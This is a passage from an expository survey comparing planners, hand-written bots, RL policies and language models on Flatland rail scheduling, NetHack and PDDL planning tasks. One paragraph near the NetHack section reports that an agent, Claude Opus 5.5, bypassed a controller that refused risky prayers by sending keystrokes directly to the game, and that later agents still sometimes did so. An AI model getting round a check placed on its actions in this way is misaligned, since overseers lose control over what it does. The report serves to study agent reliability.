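Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) describe their winning entry in *Scalable Rail Planning and Replanning*. They first tried conflict-based search, an exact method that finds the shortest path for each train separately, then searches through ways of resolving the collisions until it finds the best joint plan. It struggled with dozens of trains, partly because many trains start from the same station and the search explored every possible order of departure. The team then used it to plan for small groups of trains in turn, and found that planning one train at a time worked best.

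With groups of one, the method becomes prioritised planning. The program puts the trains in order and finds the fastest path for the first, then the fastest path for the second that avoids the first. It continues down the list without reconsidering earlier paths. In Flatland this always produces a path for every train, because a train can wait off the map until all those before it have finished. A train could arrive after the time limit, but this never happened in the first round.

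The order affects the quality of the plan. Suppose three eastbound trains and one westbound train all need the same single track, 20 cells long, at step 0. If the westbound train goes first, the others enter at steps 20, 21 and 22, so the trains wait 63 steps in total. If the eastbound trains go first, they enter at steps 0, 1 and 2 and the westbound train enters at step 22, for a total of 25. Planners usually fix the order by a rule of thumb or at random (Ma, Harabor and colleagues, 2019, *Searching with Consistent Prioritization for Multi-Agent Path Finding*). Li and colleagues generally got the best results by planning the trains with the shortest journeys first.

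The initial plan assumes that no train breaks down. When one does, the program stops trains where necessary to preserve the planned order in which they pass through each cell. That order contains no deadlock, so every train still arrives eventually. This basic version completed 349 maps. The table shows how Li and colleagues then raised its score.

| Version of the planner | Score |
|---|---|
| Prioritised planning with a fixed passing order | 282.56 |
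| + safe-interval path planning | 285.36 |
| + large neighbourhood search | 289.10 |
| + partial replanning | 291.87 |
| + lazy planning | 297.51 |

Safe-interval path planning speeds up the search for each path. An ordinary search treats every combination of cell and time step as a separate state, so a single cell in the two-train example accounts for about 400 states. If another train occupies that cell only at step 40, a safe-interval search needs two states for it, one for the free period before step 40 and one for the free period after. The time saved let the planner complete three more maps.

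Large neighbourhood search improves a finished plan. It removes the paths of a few trains (five in the first round), plans them again in a random order around all the others, and keeps the new paths if the total travel time falls. In the single-track example, it could remove all four paths and by chance replan them in the order that takes 25 steps instead of 63. To find improvements more often, it chooses trains that probably obstruct each other, such as a badly delayed train and the ones blocking it, or several trains that use the same junction. The planner needed some data too, but only to decide how many of these repairs to attempt in the time available. Li and colleagues collected it in advance by measuring how long repairs took and how much they gained on maps of each size.

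The fixed passing order can delay trains unnecessarily. If a broken-down train is due at a junction before two others, both have to wait, even if one could pass well before the broken-down train moves again. To avoid such delays, the program uses partial replanning. It finds the trains due after the broken-down train at its remaining junctions and plans new paths for them one at a time. On the largest maps trains break down at almost every step, so the team used partial replanning only on maps with up to 631 trains.

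Lazy planning brought the largest gain of the four. Each new path has to avoid all the earlier ones, so later paths take longer to find. On one map with 3,256 trains, the first paths took about a hundred-thousandth of a second each and the last more than 34 seconds. With lazy planning, the program stops planning after a few minutes, lets the trains that already have paths depart, and plans the others while those are running. This also prevents traffic jams. Li and colleagues give the example of a ring of 50 trains in which each can advance only if all the others do. At the highest breakdown rate, all 50 would be working, and so able to move, in only about 0.14 per cent of steps.

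The largest map on which every train arrived had 3,256 trains, and solving it took 704 seconds, including simulation. It is unknown how close these plans came to the best possible ones, because prioritised planning, unlike the exact solver in the factory, produces no lower bound. Prioritised planning also guarantees that every train will arrive only if its model of the simulator is correct. In the first round, the team assumed that a train can't enter a cell while another is leaving it, but the simulator allowed this if the train in front had the lower number. In the team's own tests, correcting the model improved the average score by more than twice the team's final lead over second place.

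### What the best RL entry learned

The best RL entry came from a team at JetBrains Research and HSE University in Russia. The team used PPO to train one network that all the trains shared, and each train made a decision only when it reached a switch.

The first input described the train itself, including its position and whether it had broken down or was stuck. It also included a random number between 0 and 1, drawn for each train at the start and intended as its priority. The second was a tree of the track ahead, which branched at each switch and was at most three branches deep. The tree gave each branch's length, the distance left to the destination, and the positions and priority numbers of other trains on the branch. The third consisted of messages from the trains visible on that tree. Each message was a list of numbers with no preset meaning, learned in training along with the rest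 of the network. The team found that adding these messages helped more than any other change it made to PPO.

A train earned 10 points for arriving, lost 5 for getting stuck and gained 0.01 for each cell that brought it closer to its destination. After training the first network on these rewards, the team trained a second to predict from recorded outcomes whether a given train would arrive. At first a train could depart only if its predicted chance of arriving was above 92 per cent, and the program gradually lowered this threshold. This learned departure schedule kept the map from filling up with trains.

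Training ran for at most 100,000 episodes, on fairly small maps. *Flatland-RL*, by Mohanty, Nygren and colleagues (2020), shows roughly how much data simpler learners need. They trained policies for only five trains on a 25-by-25 grid, and with most of these policies, between 71 and 86 per cent of trains reached their destinations in tests. The pure RL policies were trained for 15 million steps. The best policy, which achieved 86 per cent, was trained for a billion steps on a mix of its own experience and recorded decisions by the planner that had won in 2019. With that planner, every train had reached its destination on the maps they tried.

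Laurent and colleagues report the following results for four entries in the 2020 competition.

| Entry | Points | Trains arrived, % | Maps attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning planner | 297.5 | 98.6 | 363 |
| Best RL entry | 214.2 | 78.5 | 336 |
| Second RL entry | 181.5 | 88.1 | 229 |
| Fourth RL entry | 127.9 | 66.4 | 230 |

The best RL entry came eighth overall. It ran for the full eight hours, and the planner passed its final score within 15 minutes. Some of that speed came from a change to the simulator, which by default assembles a description of the map for every train at each step. The planner's team switched this off, and maps with 556 trains ran more than six times as fast. A learned policy needs descriptions of some kind, and computing them takes time, so running a network was not a quick way to make decisions here. The arrival rates understate the planner's lead, because an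 entry that gets further meets harder maps.

The RL entries also contained a lot of hand-written structure. All the leading ones limited how many trains ran at once and ignored cells in which a train has no real choice. The second-placed entry used a fixed rule that gave priority to the train in conflict with the most others. The fourth-placed one surrounded clusters of switches with traffic lights that admitted one train at a time, and its team considered the lights the most effective part of the entry. Hand-written rules also did fairly well without any learning. A deadlock-avoidance program in adrian_egli's *submission aiAdrian is back rl 037* (2021) scored 106.8 points on the same evaluation, with 76.8 per cent of trains arriving.

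### Deadlock as a failure of local decisions

Li and colleagues think deadlocks explain why RL lost. For example, a deadlock can form on a single-track line with a passing loop in the middle, where two parallel tracks have room for one train each. Train A comes from the west and train B from the east, and they meet in the loop. Meanwhile, train C has followed A onto the western section, and train D has followed B onto the eastern one. A now faces D and B faces C, so none of the four can move again.

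C and D had each followed a train going the same way onto clear track. If only C had done so, A would have left to the east, C would have taken A's place in the loop, and B would have left to the west. The mistake was making both moves, and neither C nor D can detect it without knowing what the other is about to do. The dispatcher in the factory made a similar mistake with maximum time lags, where a permitted move made the rest of the schedule impossible. On a railway the damage also spreads, because every blocked track forces other trains onto the remaining tracks.

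Prioritised planning avoids this because each new path accounts for the full paths of all the trains planned before it. A policy that observes three branches ahead has to predict where the other trains will go. Messages helped the best RL entry, which fits this explanation, though nobody tested it directly by giving a policy the other trains' full paths. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as a safety problem and requires that no train in Flatland ever become deadlocked.

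Avoiding deadlocks is not enough to win, however. Li and colleagues also tried a method from 2019 that makes deadlock impossible by reserving every track on a train's path for one direction. Its trains spent too long waiting for track, and on maps with 1,006 trains only 66 per cent reached their destinations in time, compared with 96 per cent for Li and colleagues' own planner. The 2019 method's total score was 44 points lower.

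The exact search failed at a few dozen trains, consistent with the usual claim that solvers can't cope with complex environments. But the winning planner, which used an equally explicit model, handled a hundred times as many because it accepted the first workable path for each train and used any spare time to improve the plan. It also had advantages that a real railway would not offer, including knowing exactly where every train was and how long each breakdown would last.

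The next competition, in 2021, added timetables and trains of different speeds. *Scalable Rail Planning and Replanning with Soft Deadlines* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that an updated planner won again with 135.5 points, while the best RL entry had 27.9, a score the planner reached in three minutes. The gap was due more to those RL entries than to RL in general, since a policy later trained in *Multi-Agent Path Finding via Tree LSTM* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) scored 125.3 on tests set up in the same way. That score would have put it between the second- and third-placed planners.

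Jiang and colleagues used much faster tree-building code to extend their network's observations from three branches ahead to more than ten, and each train could also use the others' observations. When the reward penalised deadlocks but gave nothing for departing, 21 per cent of trains learned never to leave the station, so the researchers added a reward for departures. The policy still got only 66 per cent of trains to their destinations, compared with 88 per cent for the winning planner. It also ran more slowly than the planner and needed separately trained versions for different numbers of trains.

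### Dense traffic and a policy taught by tree search

In a more recent experiment, a learned system did better. *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues, 2026) splits the job between two policies. A dispatching policy decides whether a waiting train departs now or later. After departure, a routing policy decides whether the train keeps to its planned path, takes another or stops. The job is split because a train departs only once but needs many routing decisions on the way, so a single policy would get little training on departures, which matter most for congestion.

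The tests covered five levels with 7 to 80 trains, with 50 episodes at each level and every train moving at full speed. With 7 and 10 trains, the 2020 planner got the most trains to their destinations. With more trains, the learned system did. With 80 trains on a map of 35 by 30 cells, about half of its trains arrived and at most 5 per cent were deadlocked. Most of the others never departed, because the dispatching policy held them back until it was too late.

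This result depended on holding trains back. When Castagna and colleagues replaced the dispatching policy with one that sent trains out greedily, the system did as well with up to 10 trains, but in dense traffic it had about as many deadlocks as a policy that always took the shortest path. The 2020 planner had also gained most from delaying departures, although its team introduced lazy planning mainly to save time.

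Castagna and colleagues attribute the planner's poor results to the speed setting. With all trains at full speed, about 64 of the 80 were active at once, compared with 46 when speeds varied, and they write that the planner was designed for varied speeds. The extra congestion probably hurt the planner, but the planner they cite was built for the 2020 competition, in which all trains ran at one constant speed. In its first round, it got every train to its destination on all 400 maps. Thirty of those maps had 80 trains on a smaller grid, 35 by 20 cells, with breakdowns up to nine times as frequent.

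Something besides speed must therefore have changed. The new maps had at most two tracks per city, down from a maximum of four, and episodes were shorter. The planner may also have run differently. Castagna and colleagues report that its trains often deadlocked, but the original planner's rule of keeping trains in their planned passing order should have prevented this. Either their version left out the rule or the rule no longer matched the newer simulator. The experiment is good evidence that separating dispatching from routing helps a learned system in dense traffic, but weak evidence that such a system would beat a planner adapted to the same maps.

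Much of the learned system's skill also comes from search. Castagna and colleagues trained both policies by imitation, mostly of a Monte Carlo tree search, which tries possible moves in the simulator, explores the promising ones further and picks the best. They trained the policies only on the records of trains that arrived, then used the improved policies to guide the next round of search. The dispatching policy's first examples came from a hand-written rule that delayed any train with an immediate conflict on its likely paths. The search thus used the simulator as an explicit model during training, much as the planner used its model of the track during the competition. The policies stored what the search had found, so trains could act on it without searching again.

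## Hand-written rules against learned players in NetHack

A program that plays NetHack has much less information than the winning planner in Flatland, which had the whole map and the position of every train. NetHack is a single-player dungeon game from 1987, in which the player descends through about 50 levels, takes an amulet from the bottom, carries it back to the top and offers it at a god's altar. Players call this ascending. The game generates a new dungeon every time, and the player sees only the explored parts of the current level. When a character dies, the player has to start again with a new character in a new dungeon.

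Even the properties of objects change between games. In a September 2026 Kommersant interview, *«Открытый код — то, что остается после закрытого ИИ»* ("Open code is what remains after closed AI"), Vladislav Kurenkov of the Russian research institute AIRI gives the example of a blue potion that heals in one game and poisons in the next. Mistakes can also take a long time to show. Hunger is the second most common cause of death among his group's bots, because they neglected food several thousand turns earlier.

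Nobody could write a whole game of NetHack as one constraint problem. A typical game by AutoAscend, the best bot of 2021, lasts about 28,000 keystrokes, so a plan for it would need about 28,000 variables, each with up to 113 possible keys. The bigger obstacle is that the constraints would have to describe levels the player has not yet seen, hundreds of kinds of monster and object, and the outcomes of dice rolls. The symbolic side of this comparison is therefore an expert system, which needs only a rule for what to do next.

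### How AutoAscend decides

*Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) includes the AutoAscend team's description of its bot. One part of the program reads the screen and records everything that is no longer on it, such as the layout of earlier levels, where each staircase leads, what is in the character's bag and how old each corpse is. The other part uses this record to choose a strategy, which is a routine for one kind of behaviour. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (*NetHack is Hard to Hack*, 2023) counted eleven main strategies in the code, which share many smaller routines.

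More urgent strategies interrupt less urgent ones. If a jackal appears while the character is exploring a level, the combat strategy takes over. If the jackal bites the character nearly to death, emergency healing takes over, and the bot drinks a healing potion, casts a spell or prays. Once the danger has passed, the bot continues exploring.

In combat, the bot compares 34 actions. It can move, strike, shoot or zap a wand in any of eight directions, wait, or write "Elbereth" on the floor, which keeps many monsters away. A hand-written formula scores each action, and the bot takes the highest-scoring one. Shooting requires several keystrokes, which the program enters as one action.

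Three rules cover food. The bot eats fresh, safe corpses until the character is full. If there are none and the character is hungry, the bot eats rations from the bag. If the character is fainting from hunger, the bot prays, but only if at least 500 turns have passed since the last prayer, because the gods punish characters who pray too often.

Some of the strategies contain small constraint problems. For example, the bot identifies potions using the fact that each colour stands for exactly one kind within a game. If a blue potion's shop price narrows it to two kinds, and the bot already knows that the green potion is one of them, the blue one must be the other. The "all different" constraint on the lorries works the same way. The bot also searches its stored map for paths and has a solver for NetHack's Sokoban levels, where the player has to push boulders into place without getting them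 stuck. Before some pushes it checks for monsters, since the boulder could cut the character off.

According to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024), the bot's overall plan is to stay on the first level until the character reaches experience level 8 and then descend quickly.

### What the learned entries trained on

The best entry in the competition's neural track was a hybrid called RAPH. Its team trained a network by RL to fight monsters and wrote everything else by hand, including exploration, eating and the rules for switching between skills. The network took control whenever a monster came near. During training, the team skipped the rest of the game, so the network trained on one fight after another. This used experience efficiently, but it was possible only because hand-written code kept the character alive between fights.

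The second-placed neural team, Kakao Brain, trained its networks from scratch, with one policy for most characters and separate ones for five difficult roles, such as Healer and Tourist. Each policy trained for 10 billion steps, roughly as many keystrokes as AutoAscend makes in 350,000 games. Training ran at 100,000 steps a second on 16 GPUs and 224 processor cores, so each policy took a little over a day. The team still built in some human knowledge by splitting the keyboard into separate choices of action, direction and item, because the same key means different things at different moments, and by giving Wizards an extra reward for killing monsters with spells.

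The third neural team, Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5 (no relation to OpenAI's later model), used the least knowledge of the game. It trained a network with a variant of PPO, mostly on a coloured picture of the screen. A version the team published during the competition reached a mean score of about 700 after less than a day of training on one GPU. It learned slowly, partly because it kept getting stuck in the game's menus.

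### Half a million games without a win

The competition ran from June to October 2021 and received 631 submissions. Entries could use any method. The organisers ranked them by number of wins and broke ties by median score, then by mean score. In the final phase, each submission had a day to play 4,096 games. The character's role changed from game to game, so a team could not specialise in the easiest role.

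The organisers report on the NetHack Challenge website that no entry won any of the more than half a million games, so the median score decided the ranking. Hand-written bots took the top three places, led by AutoAscend with about 5,300 points, and the leading neural entries took the next three. AutoAscend's median was nearly three times that of the neural entry RAPH, and *Dungeons and Data* (2022) reports that its mean was close to five times as high. Piterbarg and colleagues give a median gap of more than four times, which seems to refer to the purely neural entries. That comparison is more informative because RAPH was itself largely an expert system.

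AutoAscend was still a weak player by human standards. NetHack players regard anything under 2,000 points as a beginner's score, and winning human games average 6.98 million. Its results also depended heavily on the character's role. One in twenty of its Valkyries, who are strong fighters, scored more than 30,000, while Tourists and Wizards usually died early.

Ranking by median score also encouraged teams to play for points instead of progress. Several entries kept their characters on the first level, where the monsters are weak but food runs out. Hambro and colleagues think this contributed to the many deaths from hunger. AutoAscend also spends a long time on the first level, and despite its three rules, its character had fainted from hunger by the end of about a third of its games.

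### Networks trained on the bot's own games

Piterbarg and colleagues tested whether a network could learn to play as well as AutoAscend by copying it. They changed the bot's code to record which strategy produced each keystroke, then had it play 109,907 games. The resulting dataset, HiHack, contains 3.2 billion steps.

The researchers started with the Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5 network and trained it by imitation to predict the bot's next keystroke from the screen. This network contains an LSTM, which carries memory through the whole game. In the hierarchical version, one part of the network predicts which strategy the bot is using, and that prediction selects one of several smaller networks, each of which chooses keystrokes for one strategy. The researchers also added a transformer, the type of network behind language models, which uses the last 64 steps. Finally, they trained each version with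 imitation and RL together. Every run lasted 48 hours on one GPU, and the table gives median scores.

| Player | Imitation only | Imitation and RL |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 403 | 779 |
| LSTM with strategies | 614 | 972 |
| LSTM and transformer | 914 | 887 |
| LSTM and transformer with strategies | 731 | 894 |
| AutoAscend, for comparison | 4,918 | 4,918 |

The strategy labels raised the LSTM's median score by about half. Enlarging the part that chooses keystrokes brought no gain, so the improvement came from the hierarchy. With the transformer, the labels made imitation worse, apparently because that network was already overfitting, learning details of the recorded games that didn't help in new ones. RL helped the LSTM most. The best network combined the LSTM, the strategies and RL, but its median score was only a fifth of AutoAscend's. Its characters hardly ever left the first dungeon level,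 reaching level 1.09 on average, compared with 3.10 for AutoAscend's.

Larger models and more data did not help much either. Increasing the transformer version from 51 to 99 million parameters lowered its score. As the number of training games rose from 10 to 100,000, the mean score levelled off at about 1,000, compared with roughly 8,500 for the bot. The computing budget was small, and a laboratory with a thousand GPUs might have done better. But Kurenkov said in 2026 that networks trained on 100,000 of AutoAscend's games still level off below the bot.

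Piterbarg and colleagues suggest that the bot benefits from its hierarchy, its hand-written screen reader and its ability to recover from errors. Its prayer rule is probably also hard for a network to copy, because it depends on when the bot last prayed, which the bot stores but the screen does not show. The network has to detect each prayer and store it for 500 turns, though prayers make up a tiny fraction of the keystrokes it trains on. One mistake about when to pray can kill the character, while predicting thousands of ordinary steps correctly earns few points.

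### Language models and the first wins

Language models start with an advantage over these networks because their training data includes text about NetHack. They usually play through a program that describes the screen in words. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), which trains language-model agents to use skills written as code, supplements that description with a map made of text characters.

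BALROG, a benchmark that tests language models on games, measures progress in NetHack on a scale derived from human games, from 0 per cent at the start to 100 per cent for a win. The score depends on the deepest dungeon level or the highest experience level reached, whichever represents more progress. Early models made little progress despite their knowledge of the game. The best of those listed on BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* page, OpenAI's o1-preview from 2024, averaged 1.57 per cent over five games, and GPT-4o averaged 0.37 per cent.

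By September 2026, Kurenkov put language models that play directly at 13 per cent and AutoAscend at about 8. An RL agent had just reached 17 per cent, and Kurenkov called it the first such agent to overtake AutoAscend since 2021. These figures are only roughly comparable, because researchers measured them on different dungeons and numbers of games. Kurenkov also said no system had passed 20 per cent.

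OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won NetHack on 21 September 2026, on its third attempt, ascending with a Valkyrie on a public server after 37,140 turns (Kenny, 2026, *An LLM Beat NetHack*). Astra wrote its own program for playing the game, with code for the tedious parts and files for long-term memory, so it did not choose every keystroke individually. It could also look things up, even in NetHack's source code. We can't tell from one win in three attempts with a strong character how Astra would do with a Tourist, and Kenny's experiment was not a BALROG test. But AutoAscend never won in 109,000 recorded games, so Astra is clearly the better player.

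Such agents can also ignore their own rules. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) studies whether agents improve with experience, and includes two games played by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The agent played through a controller that refused risky prayers, but it could also send keystrokes directly to the game. In the earlier game, with 3 of 18 hit points left, it bypassed the controller to pray and died with a score of 576. A rule to pray only through the controller was then added to its notes. In the later game, it waited until the controller allowed a prayer, recovered fully and scored 25,822. Later agents still sometimes bypassed the controller and died while praying, so even a good rule does not guarantee safety when the agent can avoid the check.

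Search has also won games of NetHack. In *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) report that a system from their software-testing company, Antithesis, finds a winning sequence of moves within five minutes in nearly 80 per cent of dungeons. People or AI agents partly describe how to play, and search fills in the rest. This task differs from winning on a server because the system can try many continuations of the same game, and a death ends only one of them. Still, the result shows that search can succeed despite the huge number of possible situations. For an ordinary player, much of the difficulty comes from hidden information and having only one life.

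Two hand-written bots had won older versions of NetHack before the 2021 competition. One of them, *SWAGGINZZZ*, won in 2019 in only 2,087 turns by exploiting a weakness that let it predict the game's random numbers. The developers soon fixed the weakness.

### What the rules cost

Symbolic methods can work in an environment as complex as NetHack. For almost five years, the strongest general-purpose player was a set of rules that needed no training data and no complete model. The usual claim against symbolic methods is partly right, because an exact model of the whole game is out of reach for someone playing it normally, and no team in the competition won by solving one. But an expert system can handle a huge environment one recognisable situation at a time. It does so without any guarantee, and AutoAscend's three sensible rules about food, for example, did not prevent starvation.

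The symbolic entries also required human knowledge. The organisers provided no starting code for them, so teams with moderate to very good knowledge of the game wrote everything themselves, often many thousands of lines. AutoAscend also used damage formulas from NetHack's source code and from the players' wiki, which volunteers had spent years compiling. Almost none of this would help a program play a different game, whereas Kakao Brain's training method could be reused with a new screen reader and new rewards.

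Writing rules may have been the easier way to get a good result in 2021. Both winning symbolic teams had considerable experience of machine learning and had meant to enter the neural track, but switched when they found that their hand-written methods improved faster.

Language models are now taking over some of this work. Kurenkov's group has started an open project in which the models write and improve NetHack bots as ordinary code. The group's theory is that a model may be able to program a strategy it cannot carry out itself. In January 2026, Kenny believed that a language model would need a carefully handmade interface to win. By September, Astra had written the whole thing, and Kenny had not read the code.

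## Planning problems given to language models and to a symbolic planner

Unlike a NetHack player, who can't see most of the dungeon, a program solving a classical planning problem receives a complete description of the situation. Every action has exactly one outcome, and nobody else interferes. The program has to find a plan, a sequence of actions leading from the starting state to a goal. Researchers can give the same problems to a language model and a symbolic planner and check the answers by machine.

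### A planning problem with three blocks

Researchers usually write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Drew McDermott and colleagues developed in 1998 for the International Planning Competition. A domain file defines the possible facts and actions. A task file lists the objects, the facts that hold at the start and those that must hold at the end.

In Blocksworld, a standard test domain, a robot hand moves one block at a time. Suppose block C stands on block A, while A and B stand on the table. The goal consists of two facts, A on B and B on C. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put it down there, stack it on another block, or unstack it. PDDL defines the last of these actions as follows:

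```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y)
               (not (on ?x ?y)) (not (clear ?x)) (not (handempty))))
```

The precondition requires that x is on y, that x is clear (nothing stands on it) and that the hand is empty. The effects make two new facts true and those three false. The shortest plan has six actions: unstack C from A, put C down, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, and stack A on B. Stacking B on C first would achieve half the goal but leave A under two blocks.

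Three blocks and a hand have only 22 possible states. Ten blocks can stand on the table in nearly 59 million ways, and the competition's tasks involve hundreds of blocks. Gestrin and Seipp (2026) point out in *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* that planning in general is PSPACE-complete. It is therefore at least as hard as the NP-complete constraint problems described earlier, partly because the shortest plan can be exponentially longer than the problem's description.

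### How LAMA searches without training

LAMA won the 2008 competition's track for planners whose plans need not be optimal. *The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2014) describes how it works. LAMA begins with a greedy search, which applies every permitted action to the starting state, puts the resulting states in a queue and continues from the one that seems closest to the goal. It judges closeness using two heuristics, which are quick estimates of how many actions remain, and computes both from the PDDL description alone.

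The first, a version of the FF heuristic, solves an easier problem in which actions never make a fact false. In the three-block example, the hand still counts as empty while holding C, so the plan can skip putting C down. The heuristic therefore estimates 5 actions from the starting state, while the true number is 6.

This estimate can mislead the search. The hand can start by lifting C or picking up B. The estimate stays at 5 if it lifts C but falls to 4 if it picks up B, because B can go directly onto C. A greedy search using only this estimate would pick up B and stack it on C. The only move left would be to take B off again, so the search would go back, lift C instead and find the six-action plan.

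LAMA's other heuristic counts the landmarks still to be reached, which are facts that must be true at some point in every plan. In the example, A must become clear and the hand must hold A before A can stand on B. LAMA also works out sensible orders for landmarks, such as putting B on C before putting A on B, because A would otherwise have to come off before B could be moved.

If the queues run empty, the search has examined every state it can reach and reports that no plan exists. For an impossible goal such as a circular tower, with A on B, B on C and C on A, it would examine at most 22 states.

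LAMA uses no training examples, even for a domain that is new to it. Researchers supplied the knowledge built into it. Gestrin and Seipp write that the field's best-known heuristics, including FF, each took years of theoretical work and hand-tuning.

### Data paid for in advance

A policy trained for one task has to collect its own experience. Kakao Brain's NetHack policies trained for 10 billion steps each, and that training would not help them with another task, such as stacking blocks. Networks trained for planning are also specialised. *A complementary study on PlanGPT* (2026) compares a planner with PlanGPT, which has the architecture of a language model but learned from solved planning problems. Specialised policies can perform very well. In *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (2026), learned policies solved 1,570 of 1,576 problems and the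 planner LAMA solved 1,437. The lead came entirely from one domain, Goldminer, where the policies solved all 359 problems and LAMA solved 222.

A large language model has already trained on trillions of words, nearly all written for other purposes, and usually also on problems with checkable answers. In the main experiment below, each model received the PDDL files, a checklist of common mistakes and solved examples from two other domains, but none from the domain it had to plan in.

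Whether such a model is data-hungry depends on which data we count. Suppose its original training used D examples, it then serves K different problems, and each problem requires d new examples. The data used per problem is

D / K + d

For a policy trained from scratch on a single problem, K is 1 and the user has to collect all the data. For a language model, D is larger than for any policy in the earlier sections, but K is also very large and d can be zero. Spieker's claim that learners need a lot of training data is therefore still true of the total, but no longer of the data a user has to collect.

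Pretraining makes language models harder to test, because nobody outside the laboratory that trained them knows exactly what text they were trained on. Blocksworld has been in textbooks for decades, so a model that does well on it may not do well at planning for a factory whose rules don't appear in any text.

### Frontier models against LAMA

For *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight competition domains, so that the models were unlikely to have seen them. The domains include Blocksworld, lifts, delivery vehicles, planetary rovers and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The largest tasks had 477 blocks, 470 lift passengers or 78 boxes.

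LAMA ran on one processor core with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task, and stopped at its first plan. Each language model had one attempt and no tools. The standard validator VAL then executed the plan step by step. A task counted as solved only if every action's precondition held and the final state met the goal.

The researchers also gave the models a second version of each task, in which random strings replaced all the names of objects, facts and actions. LAMA's results stay the same because it does not use the names' meanings. In a 2026 revision, Corrêa and colleagues added newer models and a stronger planner, Scorpion Maidu. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 360.

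| Planner or model | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the most tasks with ordinary names, and only three fewer than Scorpion Maidu with random ones. After renaming, DeepSeek R1 solved 41 per cent fewer tasks and GPT-5 26 per cent fewer, but the two Gemini models each solved only about 6 per cent fewer. DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5 evidently relied on the words much more than the Gemini models did. Random names don't hide a domain's structure, so a model could still recognise Blocksworld from its pattern of preconditions and effects. Gemini 2.5 Pro even did better on Blocksworld after renaming, solving 28 tasks with random names and 21 with ordinary ones. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*,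 Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) had models write programs that choose the actions, and also found that meaningless symbols sometimes improved the results.

LAMA and GPT-5 solved nearly equal numbers of tasks in total, but their results differed widely between domains. LAMA solved 34 of the 45 rover tasks and GPT-5 solved 14. In the Spanner domain, GPT-5 solved all 45 tasks and LAMA solved only 15. In Spanner tasks, a worker walks down a one-way corridor, collecting spanners to tighten nuts at the end, and each spanner works only once. The FF heuristic ignores this wear, so it treats one spanner as enough for all the nuts. The search therefore can't detect when the worker walks past a spanner that the plan will need, whereas a person reading the rules would pick up every spanner on the way.

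The models also produced several valid plans of more than 500 steps. If each step had an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, a 500-step plan would succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. Even a 50 per cent success rate would require about 99.86 per cent accuracy per step.

The language models and the symbolic planner differ by orders of magnitude in the computation they need. DeepSeek R1 needs an estimated 1,000 GiB or more of graphics memory, while the planner, LAMA, needs 8 GiB of ordinary memory. GPT-5's answers cost about $100 in total, or roughly 14 cents a task.

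Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested Gemini 3 Pro and the symbolic planner LAMA on Blocksworld tasks with increasing numbers of blocks in the goal. LAMA began to fail or return increasingly long plans at about 25 blocks, while Gemini still found some optimal plans with more than 100 blocks. But these tasks have a simple solution, which is to clear the blocks above each goal block and then build the tower from the bottom. A short program written for Blocksworld could do the same, so the result is stronger evidence of limits in LAMA's general-purpose heuristics than of limits in symbolic methods. The exact planner in the comparison also had only 60 seconds per task.

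In these tests, the planner failed consistently once the tasks exceeded a certain size. Gemini solved about 58 per cent of the tasks overall, but it failed on some and then solved harder ones, so users could not tell from a task's size whether Gemini would succeed.

### Heuristics written as code

In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp asked a language model to write a Python function that estimates the number of remaining actions in any state of a given domain. A symbolic search then used the function to find plans. For each domain they requested 25 functions, tried each on training tasks for up to five minutes per task, and kept the one with which the search solved the most tasks.

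DeepSeek R1's function for Blocksworld checks every block whose position the goal specifies. If the block is out of place, the function adds 2 for that block and 2 for each block above it. If the hand is holding the block, the function adds 1. In the three-block example, A is out of place with C on top, which adds 4, and B adds 2, for a correct total of 6. Lifting C first reduces the estimate to 4, while picking up B first reduces it only to 5, so the search lifts C first and avoids the detour that the FF heuristic caused.

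The tests used 720 tasks, 90 in each of eight domains. Many were much larger than the training tasks, with up to 488 blocks compared with at most 29 in training. In the same simple Python planner, R1's heuristics solved 373 tasks, the FF heuristic 243 and unguided search 120. The best traditional heuristic in a much faster C++ planner solved 324, and heuristics trained separately on each domain solved 371. In the Spanner domain, R1's function assigns a different spanner to each nut and solved 70 of the 90 tasks, while FF solved 30.

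The method needed 99 training tasks per domain, but not their solutions. Generating 25 heuristic functions for a domain with R1 cost about 77 cents. Having R1 write plans directly, as in the other experiment, cost about 1.3 cents per task, so generating heuristics is cheaper beyond about 60 tasks, ignoring the cost of running the planner.

Plans found this way are valid even if the heuristic is poor, because the heuristic affects only the order in which the search examines states. The search checks preconditions, applies effects and tests whether the goal holds. A poor heuristic can still prevent the search from finishing in time. In Floortile, where robots paint patterns on a floor, the search solved 4 tasks with R1's function and 10 with FF.

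A heuristic can also cause a more serious error if the search uses it to identify dead ends. If it wrongly returns infinity for a state, the search may discard the only route to the goal and report that no plan exists. Any plan the search finds is still valid, but a report of failure no longer proves that there is no plan. All these guarantees, like a constraint solver's proofs, hold only if the problem description is correct.

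Other studies have used model-written heuristics in different settings, with mixed results. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) applies them to problems that are hard to express in PDDL. Gestrin and Seipp had language models repeatedly rewrite C++ heuristics that must work in every domain. The best of these heuristics solved 368 of 720 test tasks, compared with 352 for the best hand-made one. It was a variant of FF. The models had not been shown FF in that run, so they had evidently memorised it from planning research in their training data.

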